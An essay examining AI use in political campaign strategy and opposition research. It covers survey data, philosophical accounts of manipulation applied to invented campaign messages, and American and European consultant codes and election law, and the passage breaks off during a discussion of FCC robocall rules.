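# AI systems as campaign strategists and opposition researchers, and the norms they should follow

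## What campaign strategists and opposition researchers do, and where AI now helps

A political campaign is a temporary organisation that tries to win more votes than its rivals by a fixed date. The candidate and a few friends may do all the work in a village council race, but a candidate in a contested race for a legislature pays specialists, many of them outside consultants with several clients at once. These specialists now do part of their work with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

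The National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American nonprofit that trains parties and candidates abroad, has taught much the same sequence of campaign planning steps since 1999. Its *Campaign Planning Manual* lists them as research, goal setting, targeting, message development, voter contact and organisation. Professional campaigns divide their work along roughly these lines.

In a large American campaign, a general consultant or campaign manager sets the strategy by deciding which voters could supply a majority and what argument might win them. Pollsters find out what those voters think. Opposition researchers gather and check information about the rival candidate's record, statements and conduct, and usually do the same for their own candidate to avoid surprises. Writers and admakers turn this into speeches, advertisements, emails and texts. Data staff decide who gets which message, a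 task called message targeting. Field and digital staff then reach the voters at the door, by phone, by post or on a screen.

Most campaign strategists and opposition researchers work towards one number, the votes needed to win. In NDI's *Political Campaign Planning Manual* (2009), a campaign calculates it by estimating how many voters the district has and how many will turn out. Suppose two candidates are running for a state legislative seat in a district with 60,000 registered voters, half of whom will vote. The winner needs 15,001 votes. The challenger already has 12,500 supporters, whom consultants call mobilisation targets because the campaign has to get them to the polls. If they all vote, the other 2,501 votes have to come from perhaps 6,000 undecided people, the persuasion targets.

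### One vote, from the archive to a phone

The challenger's researcher reads the legislature's journal, which records every roll-call vote. She finds that in 2023 the incumbent voted against a bill to cap what patients pay for insulin at $35 a month.

Before she can use this, she has to find out whether it was the final vote or a procedural motion, which version of the bill was on the floor, what else was in it, and whether the incumbent voted on the subject again. Suppose it was the final vote, the bill also put a new levy on insurers, and two months later the incumbent voted for a $50 cap without the levy. A careful researcher puts all of that into the "research book", a long file with a source for every claim, which the rest of the campaign works from.

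Computers have helped with opposition research for decades. In 1984 the Republican National Committee set up a $1.1 million research unit that built a data bank on eight Democratic presidential candidates from voting records, speeches and press clippings. A person still had to read what the database returned, but language models can now do much of that reading. Civly, a start-up selling to opponents of Donald Trump, compiles property and criminal records, campaign finance data and social media histories. In Campaigns & Elections' *How a Startup is Using AI to Streamline Opposition Research*, its founder says that it works "in minutes, not days", gives a source for everything, and can turn an opponent's post into a script for an attack advertisement within minutes. These are a vendor's claims about speed, and they don't show how often the output is right. American Bridge 21st Century, a Democratic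 research group, used AI to vet roughly 250 Republican candidates, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*. The group has also put its research books online for anyone to use (American Bridge 21st Century, 2026).

Next the strategist has to decide whether the insulin vote matters. NDI teaches candidates to fill in a four-cell "message box": what we say about us, what we say about them, what they say about us, and what they say about themselves. The vote goes in the second cell, and the $50 cap goes in the fourth because the incumbent will answer with it. A pollster then reads the claim, and ideally the incumbent's answer, to a sample of voters to see whether it changes their minds. Some Republican strategists now put such questions to simulated voters generated by AI, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on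 AI*.

If the claim tests well, a writer turns it into an attack message, which gives people reasons to vote against an opponent. A text message has room for about one sentence. "She voted NO on capping insulin at $35 a month" is true but leaves out the $50 cap. "She voted to make your insulin cost more" goes beyond what is in the journal. A language model can produce twenty variants of either in under a minute, and their accuracy depends a good deal on whether the model has the full research book or only a one-line summary. Campaigns already use AI heavily at this stage. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* reports that Tech for Campaigns, a progressive group, claims AI cut its time drafting fundraising appeals by a third, and that the Republican firm Push Digital Group is using AI to make hundreds of variants of an advertisement.

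Finally, the data staff pick the recipients, perhaps the 2,300 persuasion targets who are over 55 and have a mobile number on file, and a texting company sends the message. Some people write back. In *The use of AI by election campaigns*, Foos (2024) expected that campaigns would soon be able to let AI hold these conversations in many languages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that campaigns were experimenting with AI texting by October 2026.

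At least five people have handled the finding by now, and probably only the researcher has read the journal. AI can take over any one of these jobs, or several in a row, in which case no person may have read the journal.

### How much campaigns use AI

The most detailed figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), the profession's trade body. Two polling firms recruited 213 US-based members by email and text message and surveyed them online between 7 and 15 March 2026, with a stated margin of error of 6.7 percentage points.

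| Use of AI tools for work | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several times a day | 23% | 48% |
| At least daily | 34% | 57% |
| At least weekly | 59% | 83% |
| At least daily, Republicans | 44% | 64% |
| At least daily, Democrats | 28% | 49% |

When the association asked members where AI had helped most, they named office work: drafting proposals and internal documents (38%), summarising large amounts of text (37%) and brainstorming (34%). Only 13% actively used AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

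The survey covers only trade association members who chose to answer, and the association gives no response rate. Consultants who like AI may well have been more likely to reply, and the margin of error doesn't account for that. Owners and partners of firms make up 57% of the sample, and 38% of respondents are in the Washington area, so it is weak evidence about young campaign staff elsewhere. Only 6% of respondents, about 13 people, do opposition research. The survey also counts how often people use AI, so someone who has a chatbot tidy up one proposal a day looks the same as someone who has it write one attack message a day. Consultants' own reports can't establish whether any of this wins votes.

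The 23-point rise since 2025 is also imprecise. The earlier sample of 200 included 61 lapsed members, who may have been less active in the trade (AAPC Foundation, 2025). If none of those 61 had used AI daily, about half of the remaining members would have, and most of the increase would disappear. That assumption is implausible, so much of the growth is probably real.

The 2026 survey found a 15-point gap between the parties, with around 96 respondents from each. Even with perfectly random samples of that size, the uncertainty on the gap would be about 14 points either way. The gap is believable because other surveys found similar ones. The 2025 survey had a gap of 16 points, and Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported a separate poll of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in which 69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats used AI daily.

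A smaller survey found similar uses for AI. Four newsletter authors and consultants surveyed 68 campaign professionals, and Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* reports that 87% used AI daily or several times a week. About two-thirds used it for research and news monitoring, 59% for drafting copy and 23% for voter targeting. The 87% figure has since circulated incorrectly as the share who use AI daily. A third of respondents had no policy on AI.

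Spending records provide a limited check on these self-reports. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (November 2026) examined candidates' expense reports and found 14 candidates paying OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and only four paying for AI that can make images or graphics. A Washington Post analysis, quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), counted 39 congressional candidates with OpenAI subscriptions, plus about 30 parties and political action committees (groups that raise and spend money on elections).

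These numbers surely understate use, because filings don't show free accounts or subscriptions that consultants pay for. Campaigns were also already avoiding the subject in 2024, partly to protect trade secrets, as Fortune (2024) reported. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told the Post that "no one is going to go around saying, 'I'm using AI.'" The surveys, on the other hand, may overstate use. The range between the two is wide, but AI is plainly routine among professionals.

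### Party differences and the Democratic staff rule

Democratic operatives have been more worried about privacy and their own jobs, according to Axios, and The Decoder mentions angry emails to progressive groups that use AI. Republican strategists meet less such resistance. The difference is most visible in advertising, where Republican campaigns and their allies produced more than 80% of the AI-generated ads the New York Times counted in the 2026 midterms, as quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

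Democrats have the tools. Schneier on Security notes that the progressive fund Higher Ground Labs has put $50 million into campaign technology since 2017, while its Republican counterpart, Startup Caucus, had announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022.

The Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the national party organisation, bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. An official told Axios in spring 2026 that Gemini fits well with the committee's existing software, and that staff were using AI more under the policy than before. That explanation concerns software compatibility, not whether one company's model is more ethical than another's. The rule doesn't limit what staff may ask Gemini to write. It also applies only to the committee's own staff, and 77% of the Democratic consultants in the AAPC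 survey used ChatGPT.

In 2024, the DNC sought a broader agreement, asking other party committees to sign guidelines on checking AI output, guarding against bias and avoiding misleading content. The effort failed, according to AP News' *Democrats wanted an agreement on using artificial intelligence. It went nowhere* (2024).

### Who has something at stake

The client wants to win, but also needs the work to be confidential and accurate, since any false claim would carry the candidate's name. It isn't always obvious who the client is, because the person typing the request and the person who would speak the words can have different interests. In November 2026 it emerged that a staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had built a program, largely with Claude, that went through 114,647 social media posts and drafted lines for Jeffries to use. His office said he had not known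 about the program and had never used its material (Mesa, 2026, *Democrats' AI Dilemma*).

The opponent has no right to escape criticism. An incumbent who voted against an insulin bill has no fair complaint when voters hear about it, unless the account of her vote is false. She can also fairly object to a search through her medical history that has no bearing on the office.

In a Rainey Center poll cited by Campaigns & Elections, 78% of respondents said it was important for campaigns to disclose AI-generated content. In the survey of 68 campaign professionals, only 12% said they always disclosed it in material aimed at voters.

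Opposition research also turns up people who never chose to be in politics. A property deed may name the opponent's former husband, a search of criminal records may return a stranger with the same name, and a social media history is full of children and friends. A tool that collects these records in minutes also collects information about these people, who have no press office to respond for them.

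### How an assistant differs from a hired consultant

A good human consultant already has to weigh these interests, so the standard for consultants is a useful guide for an AI assistant. But it doesn't fully apply, for three reasons.

An assistant may serve both sides of a race at once. In the AAPC survey, 77% of Democratic and 67% of Republican consultants used ChatGPT, while 48% and 56% used Gemini. When the challenger's writer asks a model for an attack message about insulin, the incumbent's staff may be asking the same model for the reply. A consultant who worked for both campaigns would lose both clients. Consultants can also choose to work for only one party, and nobody thinks less of them for it. If a widely used assistant helped one party even slightly more readily, it would favor that party in every race where both campaigns relied on it.

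An AI system also works at very large scale, so a small error rate can produce many errors. Suppose a model mistakes a procedural vote for a final one in 2% of its findings. A researcher with the same error rate who produces 40 findings on one opponent makes about one mistake, which a colleague may catch. A model that produces 40 findings on each of 250 candidates makes 200 false claims. Scale also affects judgement calls. A consultant who agrees to a borderline request decides one case, but a model that agrees will tend to do the same for everyone who makes a similar request.

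The assistant also has no professional reputation or licence to lose. American political consultants don't need a licence either, but they depend on their reputations for work, and the lawyer who clears an advertisement can lose the right to practise. The company that develops the model has a reputation, but it usually isn't present when the campaign decides what to send. Human accountability has limits too. Katie Harbath, a consultant and former Meta executive, told the Post, as quoted by Slashdot, that campaigns typically hand their more negative and risky material to outside groups, which keeps the candidate's name off it. Still, a consultant who invents a vote may not be hired again, while a model that invents one will simply be used for the next request, so a person has to check the legislative journal and answer for the claim.

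## How to tell legitimate persuasion from manipulation

Campaigns exist to change people's minds, which isn't wrong in itself. People object when a campaign does it by the wrong means, which they usually call manipulation. Philosophers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which forces or threatens them, but they agree on little else about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018; last revised March 2026), a survey by Robert Noggle, reviews the main definitions and finds serious problems with them. In 2025, Noggle and the philosopher Shlomo Cohen published rival books on manipulation within months of each other, and the Journal of Practical Ethics planned a September 2026 issue in which the two would debate the subject.

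Some political manipulation involves no persuasion at all. A party that redraws district boundaries can win extra seats without changing anyone's vote. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) calls this situational manipulation and distinguishes it from psychological manipulation, which works on what people think and feel. Manipulative campaign messages are of the psychological kind.

### Five campaign acts

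The definitions are easier to compare on concrete cases, so take five invented ones.

- The dam ad: state engineers have rated a dam above 9,000 homes unsafe, and the incumbent voted to cut the money for repairing it. Her challenger runs a television ad that states both facts over footage of a real dam collapse.
- The insulin text: the challenger from the earlier example texts voters that the incumbent "voted NO on capping insulin at $35 a month". That is true, but the text leaves out the new levy on insurers in the same bill and her later vote for a $50 cap without it.
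- The break-in message: a data vendor's model marks some voters as anxious people. Late in the evening, the campaign sends them a true story about a burglary. Everyone else gets a message about the police budget.
- The two promises: the candidate promises homeowners a property tax cut, and promises parents a new school that only the existing property tax could pay for. Each group hears only its own promise.
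- The chatbot: a friendly chatbot with a name like "Your Health Neighbor" talks to people about drug prices and steers them towards the challenger. His campaign pays for it, and the chatbot never mentions this.

### Five accounts of manipulation

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as films portray it, where a hidden "Drink Coke" changes what you buy without your thinking about it. Real subliminal advertising is almost certainly much weaker. It is hard to say how much an influence must bypass reason to count as manipulation. If it must do so completely, guilt trips don't count, and neither do any of the five campaign acts, since the voters can still think about what they have read or heard. But if any non-rational influence is enough, graphic anti-smoking pictures and dressing up for a job interview are manipulation.

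The legal scholar Cass Sunstein tries to solve this in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) by treating an influence as manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate. He admits that "sufficiently" is open to argument, and thinks it should be. He also gives a rough sign of manipulation, which is that people who learn afterwards how someone influenced them often feel betrayed, and are right to. By this definition, manipulation comes in degrees. The dam ad is mildly manipulative at most, because viewers get two relevant facts along with the frightening footage. The break-in message is more manipulative, because the campaign chose the readers and the hour so that they would react mainly out of fear.

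On the trickery account, which Noggle defended in 1996, a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty mental state. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. The account covers more than lying. Every word of the insulin text is true, but many readers will come away believing that the incumbent opposes any cap.

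The standard counterexample is nagging. A parent nagged into buying ice cream has given in without acquiring a false belief or a misplaced emotion.

Defenders of the trickery account also have to choose whose standard determines what is faulty. The philosopher Claudia Mills uses the manipulator's own standard, so a manipulator is someone who offers reasons he knows to be bad. That is hard to apply to campaigns because, as Noggle points out, dozens of people may work on a single ad. It gets harder when a language model writes the draft and a junior staffer approves it. An objective standard avoids this problem, but under it a volunteer who sincerely passes on a false rumour counts as a manipulator, which doesn't seem right.

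The pressure account explains nagging well. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset if he doesn't. The patient isn't convinced, and could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. Peer pressure and emotional blackmail work the same way. But the account doesn't cover Iago, who deceives Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure therefore claim only that some manipulation takes this form. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* also objects that the area between persuasion and coercion is vast, and much of it isn't manipulation.

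None of the five acts involves much pressure. A letter threatening to tell a man's neighbours whether he voted would involve a lot, and so would a chatbot that talked to someone for weeks and then told her how disappointed it would be if she didn't vote.

Noggle's 2025 book defines manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake, in an attempt to cover both trickery and pressure. The mistake may be a faulty mental state or an akratic choice, one that goes against the person's own better judgement, as when a parent who knows better gives in and buys a child ice cream. Cohen doubts that pressure always works by causing a mistake, and it does seem possible to give in to a sulking friend for good reasons.

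A fourth account makes concealment central. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by finding and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The companion article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), cites journalists' finding that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Guilt trips are again the counterexample, because people usually notice them.

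A political ad can be considered manipulative even when its purpose is obvious. Lyndon Johnson's 1964 "Daisy" ad showed a small girl counting a daisy's petals just before a nuclear explosion. Viewers could hardly miss that it was meant to turn them against Barry Goldwater, yet scholars often cite it as manipulation.

Michael Klenk defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude: he chooses a method without caring whether it shows people any reason to do what he wants. *Rethinking Manipulation* gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not be trying to make anyone believe a falsehood, because they don't care whether the news is true. Klenk used to call this attitude "carelessness" but dropped the word because it suggests laziness, and a manipulator may plan with great care. The job applicant in a good suit is a problem for this account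 too, since he wants to make an impression and probably hasn't asked himself whether the suit is evidence of anything. The same goes for a campaign that uses a jingle.

Klenk's account is especially useful for AI because it doesn't require an intention to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests versions of a screen and keeps those that increase some behaviour, such as voting for a particular candidate. The algorithm could easily end up using methods that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about whether the software itself manipulates anyone, but one option is to blame a designer who didn't take enough care.

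Without anyone planning it, a campaign can end up with a message that works by alarming nervous people. A model writes 200 versions, software keeps the one that gets the most clicks, and nobody checks why it works. In 2016, before campaigns had language models, the political theorist William Gorton complained that in some field experiments on voters, all that mattered about a message was whether it "works".

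| | Bypassing reason (Sunstein's version) | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam ad | Mild at most | No, if the fear fits the risk | No | No | No, if the campaign cared whether the danger was real |
| Insulin text | Probably | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes, if the writer knew of the $50 cap or never checked |
| Break-in message | Yes | Only if the fear exceeds the risk | No | Yes | Yes |
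| Two promises | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Chatbot | Probably | Yes | Only if it plays on the friendship | Yes | Depends on its arguments |

These judgments come from applying each definition to invented cases, and defenders of a given definition might dispute some of them. Still, none of the definitions gives much reason to condemn the dam ad, and most count against the chatbot.

The accounts differ over the insulin text. Its readers know they are being lobbied and can think clearly about what they have read, but they don't know about the second vote. Ignorance of the legislative record is hard to call a psychological weakness, so the hidden-influence account has trouble classing the text as manipulation, while the trickery account does so easily.

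The case of the two promises is similar. Each voter reasons well from what the candidate told him, and the wrong is close to lying, since the candidate can't keep both promises. If he had promised homeowners a tax cut and parents a later school bus, and could deliver both, there would be little to object to, because he would just be talking to people about what they care about.

The hidden influence and indifference accounts explain the problem with the break-in message better than the trickery account does, the reverse of the previous case. Suppose there have been burglaries on one recipient's street. Her fear then fits the facts, so on the trickery account the campaign has done nothing wrong. But the campaign didn't know about the burglaries. It picked her because she worries easily, and it would have sent her the same story if she lived in the safest town in the state. If it had sent the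 story to streets with recent burglaries, whatever the residents' temperament, most of the objection would disappear.

### Fear and one-sidedness

Stirring people's emotions doesn't by itself manipulate them. Noggle mentions Churchill's wartime speeches and public warnings about texting while driving. Few people would call these manipulative, though they aim to move people. Often the emotion is part of understanding the facts. Someone who lives below a dam and feels nothing on learning that it is unsafe probably hasn't understood the danger. Sunstein says there is a good argument that graphic warnings on cigarette packets aren't manipulation if they improve people's understanding of the risk.

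The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed a stricter test for emotional appeals. The speaker must feel the emotion, and for the reason she gives her audience. A politician fails if he fears immigration because immigrants might vote for the other party, but tells voters to fear it because of crime. This test works well for a speech that someone writes and delivers herself, but badly for material drafted for someone else. The consultant behind the dam ad may have no feelings about the dam, and nobody can assume that a language model is afraid of anything. For such material, it makes more sense to ask whether the facts warrant the fear.

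On that question, the dam ad does better than two of the most famous ads in American politics. The Daisy ad insinuated that Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war, without giving viewers any evidence. The Willie Horton ad of 1988 attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over a Black prisoner who had committed violent crimes while on furlough. The crimes were real, but a single case can't show how often furloughs went wrong. And any fear white viewers felt because of the man's race had no bearing on furlough policy.

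One-sidedness is even easier to defend. Sunstein argues that the ethics of influence depend partly on people's roles. Voters know that a campaign wants their votes, and they don't expect a challenger to list the incumbent's achievements, since the incumbent will do that herself. The political theorist Nathaniel Klemp calls this kind of persuasion "strategic persuasion". He ranks it below open-minded deliberation but considers it a legitimate part of politics.

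That defence covers leaving out the other side's arguments, but not leaving out a fact that changes what your own claim means. In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein calls two such omissions deception, though neither seller says anything false. One offers an airline ticket for "just $199" before fees bring it to $299. The other tells a naïve buyer that his house has needed no repairs for ten years, when it clearly will need plenty in the next six months.

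The insulin text belongs with them, because most readers will wrongly conclude that the incumbent opposes capping the price of insulin, when she voted for a $50 cap. Leaving out the levy on insurers is merely one-sided. The levy may explain her vote, and her campaign can bring it up, but readers who never hear of it aren't wrong about which cap she opposed or supported. The challenger loses little by restoring the $50 vote. "She voted against a $35 insulin cap and backed a $50 one" is still an attack message, and a patient who would pay the full cap would pay $180 more a year under the higher one.

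The argument from roles also requires that voters know a campaign is talking to them, which the chatbot's users don't. And the opponent, or at least the press, needs a chance to answer, which is harder when a message goes to a few hundred phones. Microtargeting uses data on individuals or very small groups to decide who gets which message, and Gorton complains that reporters and fact-checkers don't have time to follow it all.

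### The objection that all campaigning is manipulative

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that the line between persuasion and manipulation is useless, because every campaign crosses it. Sunstein says that manipulation, as he defines it, occurs in every political campaign. Every ad needs some photograph and some tone of voice, and each choice nudges the viewer. Cohen thinks there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence, and that manipulation isn't typically bad, since so much of it harmlessly smooths social life, like putting an insecure guest at ease. If Cohen is right, a campaign could hardly operate under a rule against manipulating anyone.

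Part of this objection rests on the mistaken inference that because some influence of this kind is unavoidable, any instance of it is excusable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. A passenger who uses the crush to shove a rival out the door, making him late for a job interview, can't defend himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, a campaign has to choose some photograph for its ad, but it doesn't have to target readers because they are anxious.

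Cohen is probably right that there is no sharp boundary between persuasion and manipulation, but this is less of a problem than it seems, because plenty of cases are clearly one or the other. He lists features that make an influence more manipulative, such as exploiting people's weaknesses, lacking transparency, and departing from what people expect in the situation. The dam ad has hardly any of these features, while the chatbot has several.

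Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree, and asks how manipulative the method is and whether the manipulator is benign and well informed. The second question may work for a doctor, but it is dangerous in an election because practically every campaign believes its own victory would be good for the country. An AI assistant that allowed more manipulative methods for causes it considered benign would be taking sides, so it should judge only the method.

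Another option is to drop the word "manipulation" altogether. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes people should identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is a problem. Even if a campaign manager insists that the break-in message isn't manipulation, he still has to explain why it went to anxious people instead of to streets with burglaries.

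The distinction between persuasion and manipulation matters because manipulation wrongs people, whatever it is called. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons why it is wrong. Manipulation denies people their agency and insults their dignity, and it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who usually know less about their lives. Elections add a third reason, because an elected government gets its authority from what voters decide. The political scientist James Fishkin objects that manipulation distorts the public's will for political advantage.

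The sceptic is right that accusations of manipulation are easy to make. Sarah Skwire, reviewing a book on consumer manipulation by two economists, suggested that they called certain sales practices manipulative because they thought the resulting purchases irrational. Partisans reason the same way about people who voted for the other side. Whether a message is manipulative has to depend on how it works, and a vote for the "wrong" candidate is no evidence either way.

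### Working questions

Most of the accounts support a few practical questions, though none of these gives the right answer every time.

The best-known test is whether the method would still work if its target knew about it. The dam ad would, because the campaign could tell viewers exactly why it chose the footage and the dam would still be unsafe. The break-in message probably wouldn't work if it included the line "we sent you this because our data suggests you are an anxious person". The two promises would stop working once each group saw the other's, and the insulin text would be much less persuasive if it included the $50 vote.

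But this question misses overt pressure, since a guilt trip can work on someone who sees exactly what is happening. Sunstein argues that openness is usually necessary but not enough: an audience would still have good reason to object to subliminal ads if the cinema announced them before the film. The question can also condemn honest messages. Many people would trust a text less if it ended with "we tested forty versions of this, and yours did best", even if every word were sound. Republicans and Democrats alike may dismiss a good argument on learning that a group aligned with the other party paid for it. A better question is whether people would have good reason to object once they found out, although deciding what counts as a good reason requires some of the judgement that the simple version was meant to avoid.

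A useful test for an omission is whether adding the missing fact would change what an ordinary reader takes the claim to mean. This test rules out the insulin text but allows ordinary one-sidedness. A writer can't apply it without knowing the missing fact, and a model that has only a one-line summary of the research probably won't know it. The two campaigns will also disagree about which facts matter. The incumbent's staff, for example, would say that the levy on insurers completely changes the claim's meaning.

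One test of a targeted message is whether the trait used to select its recipients gives them a reason to care about the issue. Diabetics have a reason to care about insulin prices, so it is fair to write to them about insulin (leaving aside how the campaign learned of their condition). Being anxious is not a reason to care about burglary policy. But the same data can indicate either anxiety or a real reason to care. A woman who has searched for door locks three times this week may be anxious, or someone may have broken into her house, and the campaign often can't tell which.

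The remaining question is whether the evidence supports the claim and justifies the emotion that comes with it. Anyone can ask this of a draft by a person or an AI without guessing at the author's sincerity. It doesn't help with the chatbot, which could give accurate, well-sourced answers about drug prices and still hide who was paying for them. The answer is also unclear where the facts are uncertain. In 1964 nobody could calculate how much more likely a nuclear war would be under Goldwater, so nobody could say exactly how much fear was justified.

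## What professional codes and election law require

Campaign professionals have written rules as well as informal tests for manipulation. The main set in the United States is the Code of Ethics of the AAPC, the consultants' trade body, whose members sign it every year. Most of its ten pledges are one sentence long, and none mentions AI.

### The AAPC's pledges

Members promise to refrain from "false or misleading attacks" on opponents and their families, and to do everything in their power to stop others from making them. Because the pledge covers misleading attacks as well as false ones, the insulin text breaks it by leaving out the $50 vote. But the pledge covers only attacks, and the candidate who made the two promises hasn't attacked anyone. A complaint about him would have to rely on the opening pledge, against any activity that would "corrupt or degrade" political consulting, which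 could mean almost anything.

Members also promise to "document accurately and fully any criticism of an opponent". This is the most useful sentence in the code for a researcher, and the word "fully" is a good reason to keep the $50 vote in the file. But the pledge doesn't require anyone to publish the file, or even to show it to the person writing the ad. It also doesn't limit what a researcher may look for. The code doesn't clearly prohibit a member from digging up the incumbent's medical history, provided the account is accurate.

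Members may not make appeals to voters based on racism, sexism, religious intolerance or unlawful discrimination, and must condemn those who do. The phrase "based on" makes this rule hard to apply, since defenders of the Willie Horton ad could always say that it was about crime.

The code is weaker on voter suppression. Members pledge to work for "equal voting rights and privileges for all citizens" and to support free and fair elections. Texting voters the wrong polling date plainly conflicts with those pledges. But no pledge mentions demobilisation, the effort to make some people less likely to vote. If a campaign texted its opponent's supporters an accurate poll showing their candidate 20 points ahead, hoping they would stay at home, it would be hard to say which pledge, if any, it had broken.

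Finally, members promise to keep their clients' secrets. If a consultant learns that a client is about to run a false ad, he has promised both to do everything he can to prevent it and to reveal nothing confidential. Members also pledge not to support anyone who resorts to forbidden practices, which suggests he can resolve the conflict by quitting. An AI assistant can similarly decline the work and explain its reasons only to the person who requested it.

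### The 2023 statement on deepfakes

In spring 2023 the association's board, which has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, voted unanimously to condemn deepfakes in campaigns, according to an AAPC press release. The board declared that deepfakes already break the code because they deceive, and it added no new pledge.

The AAPC statement defines a deepfake as synthetic video, stills or audio that uses a person's likeness, voice or image, seems nearly real, and is meant to mislead voters about a candidate, party or issue. This clearly covers a fabricated clip of the incumbent sneering at diabetics, but probably not invented text or AI-generated footage of a collapsing dam, which shows no person. Those cases have to be judged under the older pledge on misleading attacks.

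Members can't escape the ban by labelling the clip, since the statement calls a disclaimer "insufficient". This fits badly with the definition, because a producer who writes "this is fake" across the screen can fairly deny that he meant to deceive anyone. The treatment of satire is also muddled. The statement protects jokes that the audience is "in on", but promises support for members' humour when they use "truthful and accurate images and quotes", a condition most comic impersonation would fail.

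### Complaints and sanctions

Anyone can file a complaint, but only against an active member. According to the AAPC complaints page, the complainant must file within 180 days of when they knew, or should have known, of the conduct, describe what happened, and cite the pledges at issue. The Ethics Committee can reprimand or censure a member, take away awards or leadership posts, and suspend or expel a member for serious or repeated violations. It can't award damages, and it describes its main aim as educational.

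The association's complaint process is confidential, and it publishes outcomes only when it chooses to, so outsiders can't tell how often it punishes anyone. The association also says it "is not an investigative body", so a complaint that depends on private emails or a chatbot's logs is unlikely to succeed. A consultant who is expelled can still work in the field.

### A European code

The European Association of Political Consultants (EAPC) adopted its *Code of Conduct* in 2017. It is broader than the American code in some respects. Members must refuse any assignment that involves "undue or inappropriate influence" on the general public, so the code protects the public as well as opponents. They must also refuse campaigns that discredit a competitor through defamatory or abusive messages about private life. The incumbent would have a better argument over her medical history under this rule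 than under the American code, although an accurate and politely worded leak might still be allowed. But the European code has no equivalent of the American pledge to document every criticism.

The EAPC's *Charter for Democracy* goes further on deception and suppression, ruling out concealing one's identity and obstructing people's right to vote. The rule against concealing one's identity would count against the "Your Health Neighbor" chatbot.

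EAPC members also promise not to work for opposing sides in the same campaign. Every widely used AI assistant breaks the letter of this rule daily. But the rule is meant to prevent conflicts of interest, and an assistant can largely avoid them by keeping each campaign's information separate and helping both sides equally well.

Enforcement is about as weak as in America, with penalties limited to a written warning or expulsion. The EAPC doesn't accept anonymous complaints, but it publishes its decisions with the names removed, so other consultants can at least learn what the code means in practice.

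### What the consultants' codes leave out

Neither code limits how much members may send or which voters they may single out, or specifies what they must tell people who are talking to a machine. The AAPC's messaging guidelines cover some of this. They say that texts should name the organisation they come from and should not be designed to deceive vulnerable people such as the elderly. They also list as bad practice sending one person more than two messages in a day without a critical event such as a debate night. This limit applies per recipient, so an AI system can send a different untested claim to each of 100,000 people without exceeding it. The AAPC's *Statement on Data Privacy* covers storing data safely and honouring removal requests, but not whether a campaign may pick out voters because they are anxious.

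Codes for political parties addressed AI sooner. In International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024), European parties agreed to label AI-generated content, to avoid discouraging people from voting or using bots to manipulate opinion, and not to use sensitive data for microtargeting. They also agreed to keep personal and confidential information out of AI prompts, which the AAPC's confidentiality pledge doesn't specifically address.

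The most detailed of these codes is the *Proposed Code of Conduct for the Use of AI by Québec Political Parties* (2026), drafted by two Montreal AI organisations, IVADO and CEIMIA. It requires consent before AI systems use people's data to target them, and lets recipients find out in general terms why they got a message. Parties must label AI messages that no human has reviewed. They may not create fake accounts or exploit voters' vulnerabilities, and their chatbots must direct people to official election information.

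Four parties endorsed the code in August 2026, six weeks before a general election, but they don't seem to have agreed on what it meant. The code regulates the use of AI and plainly permits it. Yet in the announcement by IVADO (2026), the Coalition avenir Québec said it had committed to using no AI in the campaign, and Québec solidaire's spokesperson said all the parties had agreed to that. The code proposes a monitoring group but no penalties.

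### Robocalls and the New Hampshire case

American law is clearest about AI voices on the telephone. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phones and broadcasting, ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A campaign therefore needs a person's prior consent to call their mobile phone with an AI voice, though news reports often describe the ruling as a ban. It can still make up to three such calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent. The ruling is about voices, so it doesn't apply to a text message that a model wrote. Trial courts have also been free to reject the FCC's reading of the Act since the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* in June 2025.

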